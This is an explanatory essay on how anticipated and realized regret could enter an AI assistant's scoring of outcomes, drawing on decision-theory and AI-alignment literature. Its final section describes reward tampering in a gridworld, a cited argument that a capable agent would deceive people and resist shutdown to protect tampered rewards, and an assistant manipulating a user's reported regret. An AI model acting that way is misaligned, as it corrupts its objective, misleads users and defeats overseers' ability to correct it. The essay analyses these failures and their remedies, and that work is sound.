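# Anticipated and realized feelings as standards for an AI's evaluation of outcomes

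## How regret enters the comparison of outcomes

Regret is the unpleasant feeling that comes with learning, or suspecting, that another choice would have turned out better. People feel it after a decision, but they also expect it beforehand and sometimes choose so as to avoid it. Designers of an AI system that acts for a person, for example by picking an insurance policy or recommending a treatment, have to decide whether the person's regret counts when the system compares possible outcomes. The system could count anticipated regret, which the person expects to feel if another option turns out better, or realized regret, which the person actually feels after the outcome. An ex ante standard scores outcomes by what the person anticipates or cares about at the moment of decision, while an ex post standard scores them by what the person feels or judges afterwards. The two standards can lead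 to different recommendations, and they can give an AI different reasons to leave a person's state of mind alone or to interfere with it.

### Objectives, outcome descriptions and expected utility

An AI's objective is whatever its designers have set it to bring about. Often the objective takes the form of a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world, and the system looks for actions that make the number large. If a savings assistant's reward function depends only on the account balance, two customers with equal balances get equal scores, even if one is content and the other regrets turning down a fund. The features that an objective uses to distinguish outcomes make up its outcome description. If that description includes the customer's regret, the two cases count as different outcomes, and the assistant can trade money against regret.

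Most actions could lead to several results, so the objective also needs a way to score a gamble. The usual one is expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets it out, the theory has three parts: a utility function that gives each outcome a number, a probability for each event, and the rule that an option is worth the probability-weighted sum of its utilities:

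EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Here L is the option, x₁ to xₙ are its possible outcomes, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and u(x) is the utility of outcome x.

The utilities come from the person's own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4. Only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful, because moving the zero point or stretching the scale changes none of her choices.

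John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions ranks gambles as if using this formula. Independence, the condition that causes trouble, requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a 25% chance of A to a 25% chance of B, provided the other 75% leads to the same outcome either way.

### A pattern that money alone cannot fit

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described pairs of choices in which many people break the independence condition. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a version with smaller sums in 1979, and *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) uses it as an example. The first choice is between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and most people take the certain $3,000. The second is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of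 $4,000, and most people take the chance of $4,000.

Neither answer looks odd by itself. But the second choice is only the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter. Let the outcome description contain money and nothing else, and set u(0) = 0, which the free choice of zero point allows. Then:

First choice: u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000)

Second choice: 0.25·u(3,000) < 0.2·u(4,000), so u(3,000) < 0.8·u(4,000)

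No utility function satisfies both lines. Ordinary caution about risk doesn't resolve the conflict, because someone who places little value on the fourth thousand in the first choice places just as little on it in the second.

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023) explain in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* that some repairs to expected utility theory, such as prospect theory and rank-dependent utility, replace probabilities with decision weights. Regret theory keeps the probabilities and changes what counts as an outcome.

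Regret makes winning nothing a different outcome in each choice. Someone who takes the 80% gamble and loses knows they could have had $3,000 for certain, while someone who loses in the second choice was probably going to lose whichever option they took. Suppose, for simplicity, that utility equals dollars, except that getting nothing after refusing a sure $3,000 counts as minus k. The 80% gamble is then worth 3,200 − 0.2k, which is less than 3,000 when k exceeds 1,000. The second comparison is still 800 against 750, so with k above 1,000 both popular answers maximize expected utility.

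Many decision theorists think it is legitimate to count regret as part of an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary authors let an outcome include any fact about the person's situation that matters to her. The philosopher John Broome has similarly argued that if the context of a choice changes how someone perceives an option, the description of that option should reflect it. But with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, one can make any choice look consistent, so a useful theory has to fix in advance how regret depends on what happened.

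### The regret term

Two papers supplied such a theory in 1982, one by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden and the other by David Bell. Bell's article, *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, explores the possibility that expected utility only appears to fail, because money is not a sufficient description of the outcome. For a choice between two options, Koch and colleagues write Bell's utility as:

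ũ(d; y₀, y₁) = y_d + f(y_d − y₁₋d), with f(r) = 1 − e^(−λr) and λ > 0

The symbol d is the option chosen, labelled 0 or 1, and y₀ and y₁ are the sums the two options would pay. The person got y_d and would have got y₁₋d from the other option. The gap between them is r. When r is positive, f is positive but never above 1, and represents what the theory calls rejoicing. When r is negative, f is negative and represents regret, which grows faster and faster as the gap widens. The constant λ controls how fast. A utility that depends in this way on what would have happened under the other option is called a counterfactual utility. An option's score is still the average of ũ over the possible results.

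Koch and colleagues report that the formula can reproduce the Allais pattern if the lotteries are independent of each other, for example when λ is 0.003 or more. At λ = 0.003, the regret from missing out by $1,000 is about 19 units, by $3,000 about 8,100, and by $4,000 about 162,750.

| Choice | Option | Average money | Average regret and rejoicing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3,000 for certain | 3,000 | −15 | 2,985 |
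| First | 80% chance of $4,000 | 3,200 | −1,620 | 1,580 |
| Second | 25% chance of $3,000 | 750 | −24,414 | −23,664 |
| Second | 20% chance of $4,000 | 800 | −1,620 | −820 |

The result depends on the shape of the curve, and these magnitudes should not be read as measurements of feeling. A person who takes the sure $3,000 can miss out by at most $1,000. A person who holds the 25% ticket has a 15% chance of getting nothing when the other ticket pays $4,000, and the formula assigns very high regret to a gap that large.

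Allais's original lotteries offer two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. People usually choose the certain million in the first and the chance at $5 million in the second. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan prove that regret can explain these answers only if the step from nothing to $5 million weighs more than the steps from nothing to $1 million and from $1 million to $5 million combined. If regret is proportional to the gap in utility, the theory reduces to expected utility, which cannot explain both choices together.

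The Allais pattern here depends on the assumption that the lotteries are independent. If one spin of a wheel settled both tickets in the second choice, and every number that won the $4,000 also won the $3,000, the holder of the $3,000 ticket could never end up with nothing while the other ticket paid. At λ = 0.003 the formula would then give 746 for the $3,000 ticket and 395 for the $4,000 one, so it would favour $3,000 in both choices and the Allais pattern would disappear. A designer who includes regret in an outcome description therefore needs to know the joint probabilities of the options' results as well as the odds of each option, and whether the person will ever learn the result of the option she didn't choose. In a sequel, *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret*, Bell covers cases where nobody specifies the joint probabilities at the time of the decision and cases where the forgone result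 is never revealed.

When experimenters print Allais's original lotteries in aligned columns, so that the 89% part common to both options is easy to see, most people choose as expected utility requires. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, who treat the lotteries as independent in either layout, infer that these people were not using regret theory. That conclusion may not follow, because aligned columns encourage people to imagine a single draw for both options, and under a single draw regret theory also predicts consistent choices.

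A more direct test varies whether people who decline to enter a lottery learn if they would have won. In a standard lottery they never find out, but in a "regret lottery" they do. In *Limits on Regret as a Tool for Incentive Design*, Araujo, Imas and Wilson (2024) asked students in Pittsburgh to put a price on tickets of each kind, with prizes from $2.50 to $250. In one-shot decisions, the students valued the regret lottery modestly more, as the theory predicts. Over repeated draws with feedback, students at first valued the standard lottery more, and then the gap faded. The researchers attributed this to learning, since people can see a regret lottery's results without entering. A laboratory replication gave the same results, but the differences were close to zero among online participants. Anticipated regret therefore seems to affect choices, but not by a stable amount that a designer could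 use as λ.

### Regret as a feeling and regret as a shortfall

Machine-learning researchers use "regret" to mean the amount by which an algorithm's earnings fall short of what the best available choice would have earned, usually summed over many rounds. Regret in this sense doesn't require any feeling. An algorithm that takes the certain $3,000 ten times, when the 80% gamble pays $3,200 on average, has an expected regret of $2,000. Wikipedia's *Regret (decision theory)* (2008) combines the two senses, describing regret as an emotional response that one can measure as the difference in value between the decision made and the optimal one.

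Regret in the machine-learning sense, which measures expected shortfall in payoff, can easily differ from the emotion of regret. Anticipated regret and realized regret both refer to the emotion. A person who turns down $3,000 for a gamble that pays $3,200 on average has an expected shortfall of zero, yet she may feel wretched if she loses. Her neighbour takes the $3,000, never hears how the gamble would have gone, and sleeps well with an expected shortfall of $200. An algorithm with very low regret in the technical sense can therefore leave its users feeling a great deal of regret.

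### Expected now, felt later

Bell gives two reasons to count regret. Including it makes expected utility a better predictor of what people do, and may make the theory a more convincing guide to what they should do. Both reasons apply to an AI. A system that describes outcomes only in money, and tries to infer what someone wants from her choices, will find no consistent utility function that fits the Allais pattern. And if regret really hurts her, an assistant that steers her to the gamble because it pays $200 more on average is ignoring the regret she would feel one time in five. The second reason is weaker (Bell wrote "may"). Someone might regard her fear of regret as a nuisance and want advice that helps her get past it.

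A designer who adds regret has to choose between the regret people anticipate and the regret they later feel. Araujo and colleagues state the theory's two assumptions separately: people feel regret or rejoicing when they compare their result with the alternative, and they anticipate these feelings when they choose. The theory uses a single function, f, to describe both the feeling and the forecast of it, even though the forecast may be wrong.

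In the simple version above, losing the 80% gamble carries a penalty k. Suppose a woman expects the loss to hurt as much as losing $1,500 would, but she gets over disappointments quickly, and it would actually hurt only as much as losing $500. The ex ante standard uses her forecast, so the gamble is worth 3,200 − 0.2 × 1,500 = 2,900, and she should take the $3,000. The ex post standard uses what she would actually feel, so the gamble is worth 3,200 − 0.2 × 500 = 3,100, and she should take the gamble. Only the value of k differs between the two calculations.

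Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings, and predicted utility, the person's beliefs about what they will experience. Anticipated regret is a prediction that affects decision utility by shaping the choice. Realized regret is part of experienced utility.

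Their opening example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. The right-hand one works normally, but the left-hand one gives him a painful shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though their experienced utility differs.

People with ordinary memories can go wrong in a similar way. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. On a separate trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by one degree. Asked which trial to repeat, 69% picked the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. They chose by memory, which depended heavily on how the episode ended and hardly at all on how long it lasted. People are also poor at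 forecasting their feelings. Participants in other studies could not predict how their own liking for ice cream, yogurt or music would change over a week, and experimenters have tested forecasts of regret directly too. The cold-water result also complicates the ex post standard, because the regret someone experiences may differ from the regret she reports a month later, just as the pain differed from the memory of it.

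None of this settles which utility an AI should serve. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where a separate value judgment has already established that experience is what matters. They ask whether the amnesiac's preferences deserve respect, and reject the familiar argument that they do because people generally know what is good for them. They think better reasons for leaving people alone are the value of freedom and the danger that those with the power to coerce will abuse it. An assistant can give the man the safe toaster without overriding any preference, because he is indifferent. But the woman with the gamble wants the $3,000, so an assistant that served her later feelings would have to overrule her.

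## Anticipated and realized regret as scoring rules

An assistant that overrules a person's anticipated regret may be correcting a mistaken prediction or setting aside something she cares about. The word "anticipated" covers both cases.

### Two scores for one gamble

A woman can take a safe option that pays 50, or a gamble that pays 120 or 0 with equal chances. Regret aside, her utility equals the payoff. If she gambles and loses, she gets 50 less than the safe option would have paid, and regret lowers her utility by k times that shortfall. (In the earlier example, k was a lump sum rather than a rate per unit of shortfall.) If she takes the safe option, she never learns how the gamble would have gone, and we assume she then feels no regret.

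Let p(s) be the probability of state s, which here means that the gamble wins or loses, and let y(d, s) be what option d pays in that state. A(d, s) is the cost of regret that she anticipates, when deciding, from having chosen d if s occurs. F(d, s) is the cost of the regret she would actually feel. Summing over the states, the two standards are:

Ex ante score of d = Σ p(s) · [y(d, s) − A(d, s)]

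Ex post score of d = Σ p(s) · [y(d, s) − F(d, s)]

She regrets her choice only if she gambles and loses, so the safe option scores 50 under both standards. The gamble scores ½ × 120 + ½ × (0 − 50k), which is 60 − 25k. If she anticipates k = 0.6, the gamble's ex ante score is 45, below the safe option's. If she would feel only k = 0.2, its ex post score is 55, above the safe option's.

The options tie at k = 0.4, and the standards disagree only when one of the anticipated and felt rates is above 0.4 and the other is below it. Someone who anticipates 1.2 and feels 0.6 has made a larger error than this woman, but should take the safe option by either standard. An assistant therefore doesn't always need to know which rate is right.

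When it does need to know, the ex post formula is hard to apply because nobody can observe F before the decision. The assistant has to predict F, in effect replacing her forecast with its own, and the recommendation is only as good as that forecast.

### Three meanings of "anticipated"

Her 0.6 could be a forecast. If so, she expects to feel 30 points of regret after a loss (0.6 × 50), but she is wrong, because she would feel only 10. Kahneman and colleagues call this kind of forecast predicted utility. Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, point out that at the moment of choice, expected emotions are only thoughts about later feelings. Such thoughts can be true or false. If a friend persuades her that she gets over losses easily, she will revise the 30 to 10 and take the gamble.

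It could also be a weight. She may know that she would feel 10 points of regret but count each of those points three times as much as a point of payoff, perhaps because she has promised herself to stop making choices she will be sorry for. Evidence about her resilience would then not change her choice, because she has not misjudged it. Someone who considers regret a weakness might instead give it no weight and score the gamble at 60.

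The third possibility is a penalty rule, fixed now, that depends only on her choice and on what each option yielded. She decides that a lost gamble counts as minus 30, as a fund manager's contract might deduct a fee whenever the chosen fund trails a savings account. The deduction is the same whether she later feels devastated or nothing at all.

| Meaning of A | Formula | Cost of a lost gamble | Cost if she would feel 5 instead of 10 |
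|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a feeling | her estimate of F | 30 | 30, unless she revises her estimate |
| Weight on a later feeling | 3 × F | 30 | 15 |
| Penalty rule | c(choice, payoffs) | 30 | 30 |

If A is a weight, halving the later feeling raises the gamble's score to 52.5 and reverses the recommendation. So a standard she sets in advance can still depend on what happens afterwards, which matters once an assistant can affect the feeling. She takes the 50 in all three cases, so her behaviour won't show which meaning applies. The assistant would have to ask her, or find out how she responds to evidence about her own reactions.

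### What she gets to find out

The safe option scores higher at k = 0.6 only because anyone who declines the gamble never learns its result. Suppose she always learns it. If she takes the 50, half the time she will find out that she missed 120, a shortfall of 70. The safe option then scores 50 − 35k, while the gamble still scores 60 − 25k, which is higher for every non-negative k. At k = 0.6, the scores are 29 and 45. A savings app that showed cautious customers how the market had done could therefore reverse the advice that their anticipated regret supports.

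People seem to choose with such feedback in mind. *The use of crying over spilled milk* (Zeelenberg, 1999) describes three experiments in which Zeelenberg and colleagues offered participants two equally attractive gambles, one riskier than the other. Participants always learned the result of the gamble they chose. When they would also learn the safer gamble's result whichever they chose, most chose the safer one. When they would learn the riskier gamble's result whichever they chose, they chose the riskier one more often. In both cases, they avoided finding out that the gamble they rejected had done better.

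Hiding the results may not protect people from regret completely. According to *Once bitten, twice shy*, an article on how regret makes people switch choices, people can feel regret just by imagining a better forgone outcome. In the example, the safe option scores 5 points higher than the gamble at k = 0.6. If wondering about the missed 120 would subtract more than 5 points, she should gamble even by the ex ante standard.

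### Deferring to the chooser's reasons

The argument for the ex ante standard is that it respects the chooser's reasons. She takes the 50 because she wants to avoid regret, and an assistant that gambles for her acts against that reason. Zeelenberg reports that Loomes and Sugden saw nothing irrational in a person who feels regret and consistently takes it into account.

Sugden later gave a fuller defence. People often have incomplete preferences, meaning they cannot say which of two options they prefer. Such choices are hard to justify afterwards, so people foresee blaming themselves and pick the option they could defend. Sugden argued that if incomplete preferences are acceptable, so is settling a choice this way. If he is right, an assistant that treats the 30-point penalty as an error would discard the consideration she used to decide a question she couldn't otherwise answer.

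*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a utility function leaves out much of what matters about a choice. It also argues that an AI system should meet the standards of a good assistant, which requires more than matching the user's preferences. A good assistant would presumably ask why she puts the penalty at 30 before adopting or correcting that figure.

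One objection applies to both the ex ante and ex post standards. The decision analyst Ronald Howard held that preferences should concern only the futures a person faces, and called regret "a bad thought" about futures she might have received instead. If that is right, k should be zero and everyone should gamble. Zeelenberg replies that people can't just decide not to feel regret, so the sensible question is what they should do about it. That reply is persuasive when regret will in fact occur, but it doesn't justify a penalty for regret that the person only imagines she will feel.

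Zeelenberg therefore concludes that acting on anticipated regret can be rational when people are choosing for themselves and can predict both when they will feel regret and how strongly. He draws on Frisch and Jones, who judge a decision by whether the factors that influence the choice also influence the experience. By that test, the woman who forecasts 30 points of misery and would feel 10 decides badly. We can respect her reasons without accepting her forecast, because she wanted to avoid 30 points of misery and the gamble doesn't carry that risk. Similarly, a taxi driver doesn't respect a passenger's reasons by taking her to the wrong station because she has misread her ticket.

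This reply works only if 30 is a forecast. If it reflects the weight she gives to regret, or a rule she has adopted, she has made no factual mistake for the assistant to correct. The assistant can still tell her that she gives up 10 points on average by being cautious. Zeelenberg quotes the decision theorist Rakesh Sarin, who thought that decision analysis should include worries such as regret and fear, but that someone should point out the economic cost of avoiding them.

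Another problem is that an AI chooses for somebody else, which violates the condition that people choose for themselves. Hershey and Baron argued that people who decide for others should ignore their own possible regret and consider the feelings of those affected. An AI could easily do this, but handing it the decision may change those feelings. Zeelenberg cites evidence that people feel more regret the more responsible they feel for a bad result, although some researchers deny that regret requires responsibility. If responsibility does matter, her forecast of 0.6 may describe a loss she caused herself and be too high for one that resulted from the assistant's choice.

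### Counting only the regret that occurs

Supporters of the ex post standard can argue that regret harms nobody if it never occurs. The ex ante score of 45 includes 30 points of suffering in the losing state, but she would feel only 10 of them. If she takes the safe option to avoid the other 20, she gives up an average of 5 points of what she would actually get and feel, for no benefit.

General evidence about how people forecast their feelings supports this view. Kahneman and Thaler (2006), in *Anomalies*, note that people can choose what will feel best only if their forecasts are at least right on average, and find that they are not. According to Kahneman and Sugden (2005), people underestimate how far they will adapt to changed circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever currently has their attention. Someone picturing a lost gamble is prone to both errors. Kahneman and Sugden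 explore using measured experience in economic appraisal, partly to avoid these errors. In 1999, Zeelenberg considered it an open empirical question whether forecasts of regret go wrong in the same way.

Anticipating regret can hurt even when the forecast is wrong. Rick and Loewenstein distinguish the emotions people expect to feel later from the immediate emotions they feel while deciding. An investor may predict disappointment if a stock falls, and she may also feel afraid now. Suppose the gamble takes a week to settle and the woman spends it dreading a loss, which takes 8 points off her total. If she lost, she would still feel only 10 points of regret. Her total for the gamble is then 55 − 8 = 47, so the safe option scores higher. An ex post standard that counts only what she feels once the result arrives would leave out the week of dread.

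The standard also needs a rule for turning a feeling that changes over time into one number. Kahneman and colleagues propose adding up the moments with equal weight. If her regret after a loss is 4, 3, 2 and 1 over four days, the total is 10. But when people judge an episode from memory, as in the cold-water experiment, they roughly average its worst moment with its last. That average is 2.5 here, and it would still be 2.5 if the final day's mild regret lasted another week.

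Redelmeier and Kahneman found the same effect in a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute, which was uncomfortable but, for many, less painful than the moments just before. Those patients later rated the whole procedure more favourably. Regret may behave differently from pain, but an assistant scored on what the person says afterwards could do well by improving the last day and ignoring the rest.

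Another objection is that felt regret can be useful. Zeelenberg thinks it is irrational to let past regret influence a new decision, since only future consequences should count, but he argues that such regret often does people good. It prompts them to return a bad purchase or apologize, and it makes avoidable mistakes memorable. In an experiment by Taylor, participants routed trucks over a bridge or through a tunnel and were late half the time. They later overestimated how often they had been late on trips where they learned that the other route would have been on time. This distortion may help someone choosing routes. An assistant that counts all regret as bad will undervalue unpleasant lessons unless its objective also includes the better decisions that follow.

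### Regret as an incentive to pay attention

If regret exists because it is useful, it is less obvious that it belongs in the objective. *Attention and Regret* (Vaeth, 2026) models regret as a way to make people think harder before they choose. In the model, a parent shapes the emotional reactions of a child who will later face decisions under uncertainty. The child can study a decision before acting, but thinking takes effort and its benefits come later, so an impatient child thinks too little. The parent sees what the child chose and how things turned out, but she can't see how much thought went into the choice and doesn't know exactly how impatient the child will be.

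Vaeth finds that, of all the emotional reactions that depend on the choice and the result, the parent should instil regret and rejoicing. These feelings depend on the gap between what the chosen action yielded and what the alternatives would have yielded, and that gap determines how much attention a situation deserves. For choices between two options, the best reactions take the form that Bell, Loomes and Sugden had assumed, with disproportionate aversion to large regrets. The model also predicts stronger regret after mistakes in simple problems, where there is less excuse for them. The formal results cover only decision problems with a certain symmetry between the options.

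The parent's objective includes only the material payoff and the cost of attention, not the child's regret. Someone who adopted the parent's point of view would score the gamble at 60 and the safe option at 50, whatever k is, and would see the woman's caution as a side effect of an incentive. Vaeth expects such side effects. Telling people what they missed makes them pay more attention, but it also skews that attention towards high-stakes situations, and the distortions to attention and choice are largest in problems of medium complexity.

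This is a reason to give regret less weight when an assistant does the thinking, because the person then needs less incentive to think. It doesn't show that the weight should be zero. An emotion that evolved or was taught for a purpose still hurts when it doesn't serve that purpose, and the parent's objective in the model excludes that hurt by assumption.

### Regret as evidence

The scoring rules so far count regret as part of the outcome. An assistant could instead leave regret out of the score and use it to learn what the person values.

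The motive for this is a problem in inferring values from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by two components: a reward function R, which records what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the actions, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a person who always acts to get what she wants behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and always acts against her own wishes.

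They illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who calls her opponent Bob's bet while holding a strong hand. She may want his money and think, from the odds, that her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. These opposite motives both lead her to call.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act as she does. An observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions about how behaviour relates to values, and no amount of observation can supply these. In the example, the assistant cannot tell from the woman's choice of the 50 whether she cares about regret or cares only about money and lets fear distort her planning.

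Armstrong has proposed one such assumption, that people reveal something true about what they want when they feel or express regret. He imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, and who is happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. The assumption lets an observer conclude that this person prefers the sword. Without it, the observer can't rule out that the person has no preference between the gifts and merely likes to say one thing after getting a sword and another after getting a phone.

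The assumption still allows odd explanations, such as that the person wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails at lying. Watching whether she also tries to get the sword would help, especially across many variants of the situation. Context also matters, since people thanking a formal relative for a present may hide their disappointment. Armstrong suggests asking people when expressed regret is likely to be genuine. He also warns that an AI relying on this assumption alone could end up merely minimizing regret.

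Regret is useful evidence only if it is about the decision, not just its result. If the woman gambles, loses and says she regrets it, the assistant learns that she prefers 50 to 0, which it already knew. It learns about her attitude to risk only if she would still regret the decision after setting the result aside, or if she regrets it even after winning. This evidence usually comes too late to help with the decision that produced it, so it is more useful to an assistant that makes many similar choices for the same person.

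### Comparing what each option yielded

An evaluator could also do without the feeling of regret by using the penalty rule from the earlier table, which scores a decision by comparing its result with what the other options would have produced. Statisticians call these results potential outcomes, and the rule is a counterfactual utility, like Bell's formula. In an example from Koch and colleagues, a doctor counts a death caused by an experimental drug as worse than a death the drug could have prevented, and can apply that rule without a theory of anyone's regret.

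Critics have argued that such rules are incoherent. Gelman and Mikhaeil wrote in 2025 that counterfactual utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the conditions behind expected utility, and could turn people into money pumps, who keep paying to swap one option for another and end up where they began. Koch and colleagues prove that the axioms hold if an outcome includes the decision and the potential outcomes of every option. There are four axioms:

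- Completeness requires that the person can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence is the condition that the Allais choices break when outcomes are described only in money.
- Continuity rules out prospects so good or bad that no small change in probability could offset them.

Preferences over these fuller outcomes satisfy all four axioms exactly when some counterfactual utility represents them. That utility is unique apart from its zero point and scale. A fifth axiom, that the person is indifferent to what the rejected options would have yielded, reduces it to an ordinary utility.

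The trouble arises when the description of an outcome contains only what the person received. Rick and Loewenstein give an example with three gambles and three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Each gamble has the same chances of the same prizes. Choosing A over B risks missing out on $10 in two states, while choosing B over A risks missing out on $20 in one. Someone who minds one large regret more than two regrets half the size will choose A over B. For the same reason, she will choose B over C and C over A. Koch and colleagues construct a similar cycle with independent lotteries, using a utility that counts only whether the chosen option beat the rejected one.

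On their account, the cycle disappears once the outcomes are fully described, because "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are different outcomes. That removes the contradiction, but someone offered A, B and C in successive pairs will still make choices that form a cycle.

Koch and colleagues also show when pairwise choices are safe from cycles. Take a single utility that treats the two options alike apart from their payoffs. Choices are transitive for every set of lotteries, however their results are correlated, only if the utility has this form:

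ũ(d; y₀, y₁) = u(y_d) + h(y₀, y₁), where h(y₀, y₁) = h(y₁, y₀)

The term h depends on both results but not on which option the person chose, so it never affects the choice. A penalty proportional to the shortfall has this form if the forgone result is always included. The shortfall is the larger payoff minus her own, so the utility is (1 + k) times her payoff minus k times the larger payoff. Only the first part depends on her choice, and it ranks options by average payoff. This is why the gamble beat the safe option at every k once she was sure to learn the result.

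The original example charges her only for shortfalls she learns about, which puts it outside this theorem, and it can produce cycles too. Add a second gamble that pays 60 with a 90% chance and otherwise nothing, and suppose she never learns the result of a gamble she rejects. At k = 0.6:

- The safe option beats the first gamble, 50 to 45.
- The first gamble beats the second, 60 to 54, because neither reveals the other's result and so neither brings regret.
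- The second gamble beats the safe option, 51 to 50, after 3 points for regret.

At the felt rate of 0.2, the cycle disappears and the first gamble beats both alternatives. An assistant that used the anticipated rate could avoid the cycle by scoring all three options together, which would give 51 for the second gamble, 50 for the safe option and 45 for the first gamble. Koch and colleagues prove that scoring against one fixed list of options always gives a transitive ranking, but the order of two options may then depend on what else is on the list. Here, the first gamble beats the second when only those two are available, but loses to it when the safe option is added.

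Comparing potential outcomes also requires information that may not exist. In the example, the safe option always pays 50, so the assistant knows what a losing gambler missed. When both options are uncertain, separate data on each may not be enough. Koch and colleagues describe a judge who can release people before trial or impose cash bail. About 83% of those released would avoid rearrest, against 86% of those given bail. If the two outcomes are independent for each person, bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. A judge who counts a harm caused by bail as twice as important as a harm prevented would then choose release. But the same rates are also consistent with bail preventing a rearrest in about 2% of cases and never causing one, in which case the same judge should impose bail. Nobody can observe the same person under both decisions, so the data cannot show which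 possibility is true.

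## Current-reward-function optimization applied to regret

So far the assistant has only chosen between the 50 and the gamble. A more capable one could also change what goes into its score. It might persuade the woman that regret doesn't matter, comfort her after a loss, or get her to report less regret than she feels. Any of these could raise a score that includes her regret, but perhaps only comforting her would make her feel better.

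Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward, use the term "reward tampering" for the general problem in which an agent raises its measured reward by interfering with the process that computes it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that the function receives. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent that exploits a loophole in a badly written reward function is not tampering in this sense, because it does not interfere with that process.

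One remedy, current-reward-function optimization, judges all future states by the current reward function, even if that function later changes. This resembles an ex ante standard, which also judges outcomes by what counts at the moment of decision. It might therefore seem to remove an assistant's reasons for interfering with a person's regret.

### A gridworld with an editable reward

Everitt and colleagues explain the problem with a gridworld, a small grid of squares on which a simulated agent moves. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. At each time step the agent receives:

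R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The two parameters are squares on the grid. Each has a value of +1 or −1, which flips when the agent stands on the square. The user intends +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but these values start out reversed, so the agent earns reward for rocks. Another square represents the user, and visiting it sets both parameters to their intended values. The designers hope the agent will neither edit the parameters nor avoid the user's square.

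Suppose the agent can deliver one diamond and two rocks. If it delivers only the rocks, it earns 2 at every step. If it first flips the diamond parameter to +1 and then delivers everything, it earns 3. Under the user's intended reward function, that result is worth 1 − 2 = −1, while the diamond alone would be worth 1. A standard agent maximizes the rewards it will actually receive, so its best policy is to set both parameters to +1 and deliver both rocks and diamonds.

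*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes the same reasoning much further. It argues that a highly capable agent could get far more reward by tampering than by honest work, because it could collect the maximum at every moment instead of only when it satisfies a request. The agent would then have reason to deceive people and resist shutdown, to stop them from undoing the tampering. That scenario is speculative, but the gridworld result requires only an agent that adds up its rewards correctly.

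### Scoring the future by today's function

Let S_t be the state at time t, Θ_t the reward function in force at that time, and m the last time step. At time k, the two kinds of agent maximize the expected value of different sums:

Standard agent: R(S_k+1; Θ_k+1) + R(S_k+2; Θ_k+2) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

Current-reward-function agent: R(S_k+1; Θ_k) + R(S_k+2; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

The agent still predicts how the world will change, but it evaluates every predicted state with its current reward function. In the gridworld, that function pays +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If the agent flips the diamond parameter and delivers everything, it scores 2 − 1 = 1 per step under the current function, compared with 2 for delivering only the rocks. The agent therefore gains nothing by editing the parameter. It also keeps collecting the wrong objects, because the remedy preserves the current function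 even if it is mistaken.

Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, and they credit him with the remedy. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003; Everitt and colleagues cite the 2007 version) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that doing so is better than keeping the current code and continuing to search. The program can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. By that test, a function that gives everything the maximum score is usually a bad replacement, because a program that adopted it would stop working towards the original goal.

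The test doesn't stop a program from tampering with the function's inputs. In Schmidhuber's typical example, utility is the expected sum of the reward signals that the program receives. He notes that in some environments the program would get the most reward by repeating one action that activates its pleasure centre, and that it might then delete most of its software. The deletion would pass the test because the old utility function counts only reward signals.

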